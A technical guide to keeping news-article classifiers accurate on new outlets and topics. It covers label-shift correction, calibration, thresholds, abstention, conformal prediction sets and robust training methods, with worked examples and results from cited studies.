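Pure label shift leaves both error rates unchanged, so something else changed too. The classifier tested on new topics had an F1 of 0.993 on validation articles from familiar topics, so its false-positive rate there was about 2% or less. The difference between the two tests is therefore not explained by their classifiers having been trained on different articles.

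Average precision, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the articles, fell by 5.2 points, and changing the threshold cannot recover this loss. The rarity of fake articles explains little of it, because average precision barely fell on the date split, where they were about as rare. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, raised F1 on new topics only to 0.889. Choosing the threshold the same way raised DistilBERT's F1 from 0.259 to 0.802.

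### Reweighting by the new label shares

The formula for correcting probabilities under label shift follows from p(x|y) = q(x|y). Writing both sides with Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

and therefore

q(y|x) = [p(x)/q(x)] × [q(y)/p(y)] × p(y|x)

The first factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the builder scales the probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves only the weight w(y), which is the label's share of the new corpus divided by its share of the old one.

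With two labels, this adjustment is equivalent to moving the threshold. In Verma's new-topic test, about 60% of the training articles were fake, because the withheld topics contained mostly real news. If 11.9% of the new articles are fake, the odds of "fake" fall to about 9% of their original value. An article then needs an original probability above 0.92, instead of 0.50, to be more likely fake than real. The old share must come from the training data, because the classifier learned those proportions.

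### Estimating the shares without labels

The builder usually doesn't know the new shares. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate them by expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations:

1. Start with the label shares of the training data.
2. Reweight every new article's probabilities using the current shares.
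3. Average the reweighted probabilities over all new articles, and use the averages as the next shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of economy and other articles gives 20 of 100 new articles an economy probability of 0.9, and the other 80 a probability of 0.2. The average, 34%, is the first estimate of the share of economy articles. Repeatedly adjusting the probabilities to the latest estimate and averaging them again gives 26%, 21% and 19%, and the estimate settles at 16.7%. By then the probabilities of 0.9 have fallen to 0.64 and those of 0.2 to 0.05. Under covariate shift, the original probabilities would still be right, and 34% would be the correct estimate.

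The other main method uses the confusion matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that under label shift

share predicted as i = Σⱼ P(predicted i | true j) × true share of j

The builder measures the conditional probabilities on labelled old articles that the classifier did not train on, counts the predictions on the new corpus, and solves the equations for the true shares. This works even with badly calibrated probabilities, because it uses only the predicted labels. Every label in the new corpus must occur in the training data, and the matrix must be invertible. If the classifier cannot distinguish economy from society at all, the columns for those two labels are identical and the equations have no unique solution. The estimates become unstable well before that point. Lipton and colleagues prove a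 bound on the squared error that grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix and approaches zero as two labels become indistinguishable.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each class, then varied the proportion of each class in the test data. They averaged the results over ten runs.

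| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

EM was more accurate at the extremes, but both methods gave estimates that were too close to the training share. These conditions were favourable, since only the class shares differed between the training and test data.

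Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2022), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested EM with several learning algorithms and many degrees of shift. It improved the probabilities and the estimated class shares only when the classifier was calibrated and there were very few classes. With more classes, it often failed to converge, and it made both worse. A builder with fine-grained labels, such as seven news desks or fourteen propaganda techniques, should therefore test EM before applying it.

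Calibration must also make each label's average probability match its true share. If the economy probabilities on old held-out articles average 12% when the true share is 10%, EM will show an increase in a corpus where nothing has changed. Temperature scaling, the usual way to calibrate a neural network, can leave such a bias, as *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows for images. Adding a correction for each label fixes this. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM and the confusion matrix are still regarded as the two best methods that need no retraining.

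### Correcting a count

For one label against the rest, the confusion-matrix method reduces to

true share = (predicted share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose recall for economy is 0.90 and the false-positive rate is 0.10. If 20% of the new articles are economy news, the classifier correctly labels 18% of all articles as economy and wrongly labels another 8%, so its estimate is 26%. The correction gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, the true share.

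Now suppose the new articles come from unfamiliar outlets, where recall is only 0.60. The classifier finds 12 of the 20 points and again adds 8 in false positives, so it predicts 20%, which happens to be the true share. But the builder, who still believes that recall is 0.90, calculates (0.20 − 0.10)/0.80 and reports 12.5%, so the correction introduces an error of more than a third.

In Sobhy's results, recall was similar at familiar and unseen outlets for economy, but not for science and technology. Economy made up 14.3% of the articles at the four unseen French outlets, and the classifier predicted 9.1%. Its recall for economy was 0.572 at familiar outlets and 0.517 at unseen ones. Correcting the prediction with the familiar recall and the roughly 2% false-positive rate from the unseen pool gives 12.8%, which is closer to the true share. For science and technology, the classifier found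 250 of the 300 articles at the unseen outlets, but its recall at familiar outlets was only 0.598. Dividing by that recall would turn the 250 into 418, even before counting false positives.

On ISOT's new topics, the linear classifier labelled 16.1% of articles fake. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the random split gives 15.8%, but the true share was 11.9%. DistilBERT labelled about 80% fake, and the correction would barely change that figure because DistilBERT had made almost no errors on the random split.

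A correction for one label can also fail when the shares of the other labels change. Economy's false positives come mostly from neighbouring desks such as politics and society, so its false-positive rate rises when those desks make up more of the corpus and sport makes up less. Using the full confusion matrix accounts for this, but it requires enough labelled articles for every desk.

### When to assume label shift

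The assumption that each label covers the same mix of articles in both corpora is safest when the shift comes from how the training set was built. If the training set contains equal numbers of articles from each desk, drawn at random from the same outlets and months as the corpus to be labelled, only the label shares differ. The assumption is still plausible for the same outlets a few weeks later. It needs evidence for new outlets, because their economy articles may be about different things.

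González and colleagues tested methods for estimating class shares under several kinds of shift. Many that worked well under label shift did not work well under the other kinds, and none was reliable under all. Under covariate shift, even a perfectly estimated confusion matrix can give misleading estimates. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains that covariate shift leaves the relationship between the full text and its label unchanged, but replacing the text with a simpler summary, such as a predicted label, can break that relationship.

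A builder can test the correction before relying on it. González and colleagues describe a protocol that draws many test samples with label shares from 0% to 100%. Running it on outlets held out of training shows whether the corrected counts are closer to the truth than the plain counts when both the label shares and the outlets differ from the training data. A negative estimate means that the old false-positive rate no longer applies or the sample is very small. For example, the correction gives −5% if the classifier marks 6% of articles as economy and its false-positive rate is supposed to be 10%.

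The most direct check is to label a sample from the new corpus and compare recall and false-positive rates with the old ones. If they differ, the builder should use the new rates. Without such a sample, reporting a range is more honest than giving a single estimate. For example, if recall varied from 0.60 to 0.90 across held-out outlets and the false-positive rate stayed at 0.10, then for a predicted share of 20%, the true share could be anywhere from 12.5% to 20%.

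### Temperature scaling

Thresholds are easier to choose if a stated probability of 0.80 means that the classifier is right 80% of the time. An encoder's output layer gives each label a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all scores by one number T first:

P(label i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

The builder chooses the T that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels of held-out articles. If a classifier has two labels whose scores differ by 4, the more likely label has a probability of 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. A value below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. Changing T doesn't change which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents alongside this method, also adds a constant to the score of a yes-or-no classifier,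 so it can correct a general tendency to predict yes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. The builder sorts articles into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of articles. ECE can be low despite large errors in opposite directions, because they can cancel out within a bin. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured ECE for Laya, an encoder that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. They used 1,065 synthetic texts, such as support tickets, labeled by a language model.

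Overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073, but average confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. The average ECE over the groups of questions was 0.143. A single temperature raised overall ECE to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. A separate temperature for each group cut the group average to 0.073, and ten labelled texts per group were enough to cut it to 0.089.

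News outlets or desks could differ in the same way, so the builder should measure calibration for each. But separate temperatures do not always carry over to new data. Khan and Misri repeated the procedure with 33 versions of the model. It lowered the group average for 31 of them when the fitting and test texts came from the same pool, but for only 21 when they held out a whole set of texts.

Other recent studies of text classifiers find that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar material. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), biomedical classifiers had an expected calibration error of 5.8% on tasks seen in training and 17.5% on held-out tasks, both after temperature scaling. Khan and Misri cite a Turkish model for which temperature scaling improved calibration on development data but raised calibration error on held-out questions from 0.027 to 0.045.

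When only the texts have changed, the builder can fit the temperature on old articles weighted by how closely they resemble the new corpus. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this kind of weighting requires an unchanged labelling rule and an old corpus that covers every kind of text in the new one. It also cautions against concluding that the rule has changed just because one attempt at weighting fails. There is less evidence on annotation shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the earlier work it reviews on calibration under shift did not study changes in the distribution of human labels.

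### A threshold for each label

A project that only needs to find economy articles can treat the label as a yes-or-no question with its own threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of these articles but also produces more false positives. The best threshold can be quite different on a new corpus, even when the classifier still ranks the articles well.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned a Polish encoder for content moderation, with labels for five kinds of harmful text, and tested it on 520 prompts written as instructions, a style uncommon in training. For self-harm, ROC-AUC was still 0.94, but the average predicted probability for texts with that label was 0.27, compared with 0.81 on familiar data. With a threshold of 0.5 for every label, macro-F1 was 0.178. Platt scaling fitted on familiar data raised it only to 0.218. Thresholds chosen on the test prompts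 themselves gave 0.603, so most of the loss came from using 0.5.

Choosing thresholds on the test data inflates the classifier's scores. For a later version of the model, Górski and colleagues therefore used 172 of the prompts to set the thresholds and the other 348 to test them. Macro-F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.603 with a threshold for each label, and to 0.699 when they also fitted a temperature for each label.

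They credit temperature scaling for the success of the last step, but a threshold alone could have produced exactly the same decisions, because dividing one label's scores by a constant does not change their order. The temperature probably helped because it let the search reach much lower cut-offs. The label "crime" applied to 97% of the prompts, and when Górski and colleagues tried the fitted settings on other data, they flagged every harmless text as crime. Refitting on a sample with many harmless texts cut false alarms to 5.5% of such texts, but lowered macro-F1 on the 520 prompts from 0.700 to 0.496.

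A sample for choosing the economy threshold therefore has to include many articles from other desks, preferably in their natural proportions. Rare labels need extra care because scores based on a few examples are imprecise. The Polish prompts contained only four vulgar texts, which is one reason the 95% interval around the macro-F1 of 0.699 runs from 0.493 to 0.797.

### Letting the classifier abstain

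The builder can also leave low-confidence articles to human readers. **Coverage** is the share of articles that the classifier labels, and **risk** is the share of those labels that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, the builder sorts labelled articles by confidence and calculates the risk for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. If risk is 3% at a coverage of 60% and 10% at a coverage of 85%, a builder who accepts a risk of 10% can leave 15% of the articles to human readers.

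Khan and Misri set a target risk of 10% for Laya. With one cut-off on the original confidences, the model answered 6.9% of the questions and got 13.0% of those wrong. After they fitted a temperature for each group, it answered 46.3% with a risk of 10.5%. Using the original confidences with a separate cut-off for each group, it answered 45.4% with a risk of 10.3%, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. For news, this suggests setting a cut-off for each desk before trying to improve the probabilities.

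Calibration can still make the curve easier to use. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), temperature scaling spread out a text classifier's scores, so a wider range of cut-offs became useful.

A curve measured on the old corpus is no guarantee of performance on a new one if confident errors become more common. The AI-text detector that Shen and colleagues tested had near-maximum confidence in its labels for almost every text from unseen domains, including those it misclassified, so abstaining on the few remaining texts would have made almost no difference.

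Abstention can also distort counts. If the classifier abstains on 10% of sport articles and 60% of economy articles, the remaining labels will greatly understate the number of economy articles. The builder should report coverage for each label and add the human labels for the omitted articles before counting.

### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction gives each article a set of possible labels, such as "economy or society", instead of a single one. In the per-label version, the builder does the following for economy:

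1. Take n labelled economy articles that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus its economy probability.
3. Choose the error rate α to be allowed, and find the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.
4. Include economy in a new article's set whenever its score is no higher than that value.

With 99 articles and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, every article with an economy probability of at least 0.15 gets economy in its set. If new economy articles come from the same distribution as the 99, at least 90% of them will have the correct label in their sets, on average over possible calibration samples. This holds even if the classifier is not calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

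Under label shift this guarantee still holds, since economy articles in the new corpus resemble those in the old one, but a guarantee for all labels together does not. If the sets contain the right label for 60% of economy articles and 93.3% of the others, the overall rate is 90% when economy articles make up 10% of the corpus and 83% when they make up 30%.

When the texts within a label change, the per-label guarantee weakens as well. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves a limit for false alarms in detecting AI-written text, and the same argument applies to missed labels:

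error rate ≤ α + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of texts. If a second classifier can tell old economy articles from new ones with a 10% error rate on equal numbers of each, TV is at least 1 − 2 × 0.10, or 0.80. With α = 0.10, the bound allows an error rate of 90% or more. If the second classifier fails to tell them apart, that doesn't prove that TV is small, and according to the paper, a small sample from the new corpus can't prove it either.

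Annotation shift can break the guarantee even when the texts don't change. If the coastal paper files strike stories under society, but the classifier gives economy a high probability and society almost none, the prediction sets for those stories will leave out the paper's own label.

If the builder calculates the cut-offs from labelled articles in the new corpus, the guarantee holds again for later articles from the same source. For α = 0.10, this takes at least 9 articles per label. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the label has to go into every set. If there are many more, *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) suggests using some to improve the probabilities and the rest to set the cut-offs. Better probabilities make the sets smaller, which matters because a set that contains five of the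 seven desks is of little use for counting economy articles.

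## Training models that carry over to new corpora

A classifier that has learned to recognise outlets instead of political leanings must be retrained, because changing its threshold won't fix the problem. The available methods differ most in what they require. Some need only a better choice of training articles. Others need the outlet or topic of every training article, which news corpora often record. The rest need articles from the new corpus, either unlabelled or with a few hundred labels. Researchers have tested few of these methods on unseen news outlets, so several of the gains reported here were measured on changes of topic or on other kinds of text.

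### More outlets for each label

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their held-out-publisher test on misinfo-general with fewer outlets in training. For each publisher rating, such as "satire" or "questionable source", they kept only the one, two or three most prolific outlets and did not change the test set. Every training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. With one outlet per rating, the gap in Matthews correlation between outlets seen in training and unseen outlets grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5. The gap shrank as they added outlets.

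The wider gap of 0.5 overstates the damage on unseen outlets. With all outlets in training, the classifier scored 0.48 on familiar outlets and 0.37 on unseen ones. Unless the score on unseen outlets fell below zero, the score on familiar ones must have risen to at least 0.5, which is plausible because a handful of outlets is easy to tell apart. The score on unseen outlets then fell by at most 0.37, though a drop that large would leave the classifier guessing.

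In another experiment, the classifier was trained on the 2021 articles 15 times, with each outlet left out of five of the runs. For most outlets, the classifier's confidence in the correct label hardly depended on whether that outlet was in the training data, apparently because it had learned enough from similar outlets. The exceptions were mostly large, reliable outlets, including the BBC and CBS News.

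Balancing the outlets already in the French corpus made no detectable difference. When Sobhy reduced *Le Monde*'s share of the training articles, the 95% interval for the change in macro-F1 on unseen outlets ran from −0.019 to +0.027, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

This is probably because all 13 outlets were still in the training set, so its variety had not changed, and because French outlets publish articles for nearly every desk, so recognising that an article is from *Le Monde* does little to identify its desk. In misinfo-general, by contrast, all of an outlet's articles have the same label. Balancing is therefore most promising where the outlet predicts the label. In that case, the builder should limit each outlet's share of a label, not its share of the whole corpus. A website that supplies 90% of the satire is a problem even if it supplies only 1% of all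 articles.

### Removing topics peculiar to the training corpus

A corpus can also contain too much material that other corpora lack. The best evidence on removing such material comes from abuse detection. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, studied 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled toxic or normal. They sorted the comments into 20 topics with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Judging by each topic's ten most typical words, they classed 11 topics as being about Wikipedia itself, including editing, deletion and copyright. These topics accounted for 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

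A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia topics mislabelled many ordinary tweets as toxic. It had probably learned that normal comments are about editing an encyclopedia. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then trained BERT on the full corpus and on two reduced versions, and measured the share of each type of tweet it labelled correctly.

| Type of tweet | All comments | Normal comments on Wikipedia topics removed | All comments on Wikipedia topics removed |
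|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Macro-F1 on the tweets rose from 0.89 to 0.91 in the first reduced version and to 0.90 in the second. On Wikipedia comments it stayed at 0.89. The gains are small, but with the second version the builder can remove whole topics before paying anyone to label them.

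The classifier found fewer racist tweets after the full removal, which shows the risk of deleting too much. It also missed most sexist and racist tweets in every version, because the training data barely covers those labels and deleting comments adds no examples of them. In a coastal newspaper's archive, tide tables and ferry timetables would be safe to delete, but deleting everything about fishing might remove most of the paper's economy news.

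### Disabling features by hand

A builder can also repair a classifier after training, by switching off the parts that respond to irrelevant text. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested this with a small neural network that turns each text into 30 numbers, called features. Each feature responds to certain short phrases, which the software displays as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers say which label the phrases suggest, if any. If the majority's answer differs from the label that the feature supports, the builder disables the feature. The probabilities are then

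p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

where f holds the features, W their weights for each label and b a constant for each label. Q contains ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. Finally, the builder retrains the output layer on the original training texts.

In one test, the classifier learned to separate Christian from atheist posts in old internet discussion groups, then labeled web pages on the same two subjects. Many of its features for atheism responded to the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 of the 30 features raised macro-F1 on the web pages from 0.731 to 0.799 and lowered it on the discussion posts from 0.853 to 0.828. The drop on the discussion posts would be expected after removing a shortcut learned from them.

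The method works poorly when one feature responds to both useful and harmful phrases. In a test on abusive language, many features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women, and the workers' choices made the classifier's gender bias worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT would take far more effort to inspect because it has 768 features before its output layer. With a bag of words, the builder can delete words directly, but Verma's experiment on ISOT suggests that this will not remove a shortcut spread over a thousand of them.

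### Training against the outlet's identity

If the corpus records the outlet of each article, training can discourage the encoder from storing it. Baly and colleagues did this on AllSides with adversarial training. They attached two output layers to the encoder, one to predict the article's political leaning and the other to predict its outlet. The encoder and the leaning layer minimise

L(leaning) − c × L(outlet)

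where each L is a prediction loss, summed over the training articles, and c sets how much the outlet matters. The outlet layer meanwhile tries to make L(outlet) as small as possible. In each training step:

1. Both layers make their predictions from the encoder's output.
2. Each layer adjusts its own weights to predict better.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights to help the leaning layer.
4. It also adjusts them to hinder the outlet layer, using that layer's gradient (the direction in which each weight should move) multiplied by −c.

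The last step is called gradient reversal. The best value of c was 0.7. The original version of the method, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, needs no outlet names because its second layer separates old articles from unlabelled new ones.

On the 12 unseen outlets, BERT's accuracy rose from 36.8% to 46.2%, and its macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.44. An older LSTM network improved by about as much. But BERT was still only slightly more accurate than always choosing the most common label, which gives 41.7%. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 12 test outlets and one training run.

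Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) got worse results with gradient reversal in *Modular Domain Adaptation*. They tested it on the Media Frames Corpus, holding out each of six policy issues in turn. RoBERTa's average accuracy over 15 frames was 59.9% with ordinary training and 20.2% with gradient reversal. Gradient reversal also lowered accuracy on two of the three other datasets they tested and raised it by half a point on the third.

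### Why matching can erase a small label

Adversarial training tries to give the encoder's output the same distribution in every outlet or corpus. If it succeeds, the classifier must also predict each label equally often in all of them, because it sees only that output. This is a problem when the true label shares differ. A classifier's error rate is at least the difference between the predicted and true share of any one label, so for economy

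error on old corpus + error on new corpus ≥ |p(economy) − q(economy)|

where p and q are the true shares. If economy makes up 10% of one corpus and 30% of the other, the two error rates add up to at least 20 points, however good the encoder is.

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a classifier misses most articles with a rare label. Suppose satire makes up 1% of the training corpus and 5% of the new one. A classifier that is perfect on the training corpus labels 1% of its articles satire, and if its outputs are matched across the two corpora, it also labels 1% of the new articles satire. Its recall for satire in the new corpus is then at most 20%, but its accuracy could still be 96%. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, matching reduces the distance between the corpora but can raise the best joint error, which can't be measured without labels from the new corpus.

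AllSides is an extreme case because almost every outlet has a single leaning. An encoder that removed all information about the outlet would give left-wing and right-wing outlets the same predictions. The gain on AllSides must therefore come from removing only part of that information, and choosing how much to remove requires validation outlets that are absent from training.

Frame shares also vary by issue. For example, news about climate change is more often about capacity and resources than about crime. This variation may have contributed to RoBERTa's poor result, but training probably went wrong in some other way too, which is a reason for caution. RoBERTa's accuracy of 20.2% is below the 27.6% that always predicting the most common frame would give, and logistic regression with gradient reversal lost less than a point on the same data.

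Before using the method, the builder can resample the articles so that every outlet has the same mix of labels, or match the outlets separately within each label. Neither is possible for an unlabelled corpus unless the builder first estimates its label shares, which requires further assumptions.

### Triplets of articles

Another way to weaken house style is to train the encoder on comparisons. Baly and colleagues used triplets made up of an anchor article, a positive example with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a negative example with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. The loss for a triplet is

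max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where a, p and n are the encodings of the three articles, D is the distance between two encodings, and ε is a margin. The loss is zero once the positive example is closer to the anchor than the negative one by at least ε. House style works against the encoder here, because the two articles that must end up far apart come from the same outlet. All three articles were on the same topic, so topic could not separate them either.

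After this pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, BERT reached 51.4% on the unseen outlets, with a macro-F1 of 0.48. It recovered about a third of the 43 points it had lost in moving from familiar to unseen outlets.

The negative examples are hard to find. Two articles from one outlet can have different leanings only if at least one of them differs from the outlet's own rating, and AllSides has 1,080 such articles. Each must therefore appear in more than 32 of the 35,017 triplets on average. With publisher-level labels, there would be no negative examples. Desk labels suit the method much better because one newspaper prints both economy and society articles, but nobody seems to have tested the method with such labels.

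Zhou and colleagues' attempt to optimise the distances between news sites brought no significant gain.

### Comparing reports of the same story

Articles on the same topic can cover very different stories, so *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared reports of the same story. It collected American political news from 11 outlets and matched articles that were published within three days of each other and shared words and names. This gave about a million groups, averaging 4.3 articles each.

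They then continued RoBERTa's pretraining with three losses. The ideology loss uses triplets in which the positive example comes from an outlet on the anchor's side and the negative one from an outlet on the opposite side, all reporting the same story. The story loss keeps the same anchor and positive example, but its negative example is a different story from the anchor's own outlet, so that house style alone cannot bring articles together. The third loss is RoBERTa's usual task of guessing hidden words, with names and emotional words hidden more often. The total is

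0.25 × L(ideology) + 0.25 × L(story) + 0.5 × L(hidden words)

After fine-tuning on 11 tasks about ideology and stance, the model averaged a macro-F1 of 67.7, compared with 64.1 for RoBERTa. The gain was almost ten points on a three-label version of the hyperpartisan news task, but only 0.1 points on AllSides (74.9 compared with 74.8).

The AllSides comparison split articles by date, so it provides little evidence about performance on unseen outlets. In one variant, Liu and colleagues replaced the triplets with direct prediction of each article's ideology label, which is based on its outlet. Macro-F1 on AllSides rose by 4.7 points, but the average over all tasks fell slightly. A model that recognised outlets would produce that pattern, since recognising them helps when the same outlets appear in the test set.

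The most relevant comparison is on the original hyperpartisan task, because the competition's organisers kept training and test publishers separate. The new model's accuracy was 85.2% and RoBERTa's was 84.3%, a difference that would be about six articles on the competition's 628-article test set. Same-story pretraining seems useful for classifying ideology in general, but the evidence that it helps with new outlets is weak.

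### When the outlet's followers supply the answer

Baly and colleagues report their highest accuracy on unseen AllSides outlets, 72.0%, for a classifier that receives information about the outlet's Twitter followers along with the article. They collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet, encoded them as numbers, and gave the classifier the average.

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
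|---|---|---|
| Article, ordinary training | 36.8% | 0.36 |
| Article, triplet pretraining | 51.4% | 0.48 |
| Follower descriptions only | 62.7% | 0.60 |
| Follower descriptions and article, ordinary training | 63.1% | 0.60 |
| Follower descriptions and article, triplet pretraining | 72.0% | 0.64 |

A classifier that used only follower descriptions beat every model that used only the article. These descriptions are the same for all of an outlet's articles, so the classifier must give all those articles the same label, and its 62.7% score measures how well it classifies 12 outlets.

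Adding the article with triplet pretraining raised accuracy by another 9.3 points, but this does not prove that the model was judging individual articles. If the text changes the prediction for one of the 12 outlets from the wrong label to the right one, accuracy can rise by up to 8.3 points. Scores for each outlet, or for the articles whose labels differ from their outlet's rating, would show whether the model was judging individual articles.

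So the 72.0% mostly reflects outlet classification. This can be useful for a new, unrated outlet with enough followers. For a rated outlet, copying the rating is simpler and, on AllSides, correct for about 97% of articles. Neither approach can identify a moderate article in a partisan newspaper.

### Robust optimisation and invariance

Two other methods use outlet names without trying to hide the outlet. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all articles, so a large outlet can outweigh several small ones. **Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst outlet:

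minimise maxᵍ L(g)

where L(g) is the average loss on outlet g. In practice, each outlet has a weight, which grows when its loss is high, and the model minimises the weighted sum.

The method comes with a guarantee, but a narrow one. If a new outlet's articles are a mixture of those from the training outlets, with shares a(g), its loss is

Σᵍ a(g) L(g) ≤ maxᵍ L(g)

The guarantee doesn't cover a new outlet whose house style or subjects appear at none of the training outlets, because such an outlet isn't a mixture of them. The training outlet with the highest loss may also be a poor guide to new outlets. If one newspaper categorizes stories about strikes unpredictably, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and training keeps increasing its weight.

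When articles are not labelled by group, a second model can be used to find the difficult ones. Michel trains a classifier against an adversary that gives more weight to the kinds of text on which the classifier does worst. The resulting models were more robust than those from other robust optimisation methods in tests that included toxicity detection. This supports using an adversary for robust optimisation, but it is not evidence of how the models would perform on unseen news outlets.

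**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) looks for features that support the same prediction rule at every outlet. A common version minimises

Σᵍ [ L(g) + c × (dL(g)/ds)² ]

where s multiplies all of the classifier's scores and the derivative is taken at s = 1. The multiplier s is the inverse of the temperature used in calibration, so the penalty is zero only if the best temperature for each outlet is 1. A byline format that indicates "economy" 95% of the time at one newspaper and 60% at another would break this rule, because no single score for it can be right at both.

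IRM doesn't serve its purpose if every outlet has only one label, because a classifier can make its loss and penalty almost zero within each outlet by memorising the outlet. The builder should then combine outlets into groups with mixed labels. A large encoder causes a similar problem for both methods because it can fit nearly every training article. All the losses then approach zero, so no outlet is much worse than the others and there is little left to penalise in unstable features. Stopping training early can help.

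Neither group DRO nor IRM has an established advantage over ordinary training when models are tested on unseen news outlets. A fair comparison of the three methods requires the same held-out outlets and the same amount of tuning for each.

### "Unseen domains" in fake-news detection

Domains in papers on cross-domain fake-news detection are usually subjects, although the methods are often presented as what someone building a classifier needs. A recent example is DAUD, from *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which uses politics, entertainment and COVID-19 as its three domains. The split does not separate outlets, so the same outlet could appear in both the training and test data.

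DAUD also needs a record of the news that each user has shared and commented on. A large language model summarises each article and writes a profile of each user from that record. It then predicts what else the user would share and writes comments in the user's style. A second part of the system combines the model's output with the original data and is designed to keep only the features that the domains have in common. The table gives F1 in percent.

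| Subject | DAUD, subject in training | DAUD, subject held out | Best of six other methods, subject held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 96.5 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Entertainment | 89.1 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| COVID-19 | 92.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 |

DAUD's ROC-AUC fell by 16 to 19 points when the subject was held out of training, far more than its lead of about two points over the other methods. EANN, an older method based on adversarial training, scored only 52 to 58. Three methods that had done well with the subject in training lost 25 to 29 points on average when it was held out.

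Yang and colleagues did not compare DAUD with other recent methods based on language models, because those methods do not explicitly transfer knowledge between domains, so it's unclear whether DAUD is better. They also leave domains without shared users to future work, which excludes most newspaper archives from the method for now. For someone training a model on articles alone, the main lesson is to check how a paper defines "unseen".

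### Using unlabelled articles from the new corpus

Continued pretraining needs only unlabelled text from the new corpus. Developers first train the encoder to predict hidden words in that text, which they hope will teach it how the new outlets use words like "landing" or "quota". They then fine-tune it on the old labels.

Liu and colleagues tested this extra pretraining with their 11-outlet news corpus. RoBERTa's average over the 11 tasks was 64.1 without it and 64.0 with it, and its score on AllSides fell from 74.8 to 73.5. The model became better at predicting news text but not at classifying it. RoBERTa's original training text was about 16 times as large as the news corpus, so the news may have added little that was new. The method could still help with dialect or specialist reporting that the encoder has rarely seen. The extra text came from broad news articles rather than from each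 test set, so the result does not prove that pretraining on the new corpus itself would fail.

Importance weighting makes the old labelled articles resemble the new corpus. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × loss(xᵢ, yᵢ)

with w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the same weight that can be used to estimate accuracy. Under covariate shift, this average approaches the loss on the new corpus as the sample grows. Under annotation shift it does not, because the old labels are still wrong for the new outlet.

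The method fails when few old articles resemble the new ones. A rough measure of how many articles the weighted sample is worth is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If 990 of 1,000 articles have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten, which are about ports, have a weight of 90, the effective sample size is about 12 articles. The weights may also have little effect on a large encoder, since it can fit the heavily and lightly weighted articles alike. Chen and colleagues also object that reweighting requires the original training articles, which the publisher of a model may be unable to share.

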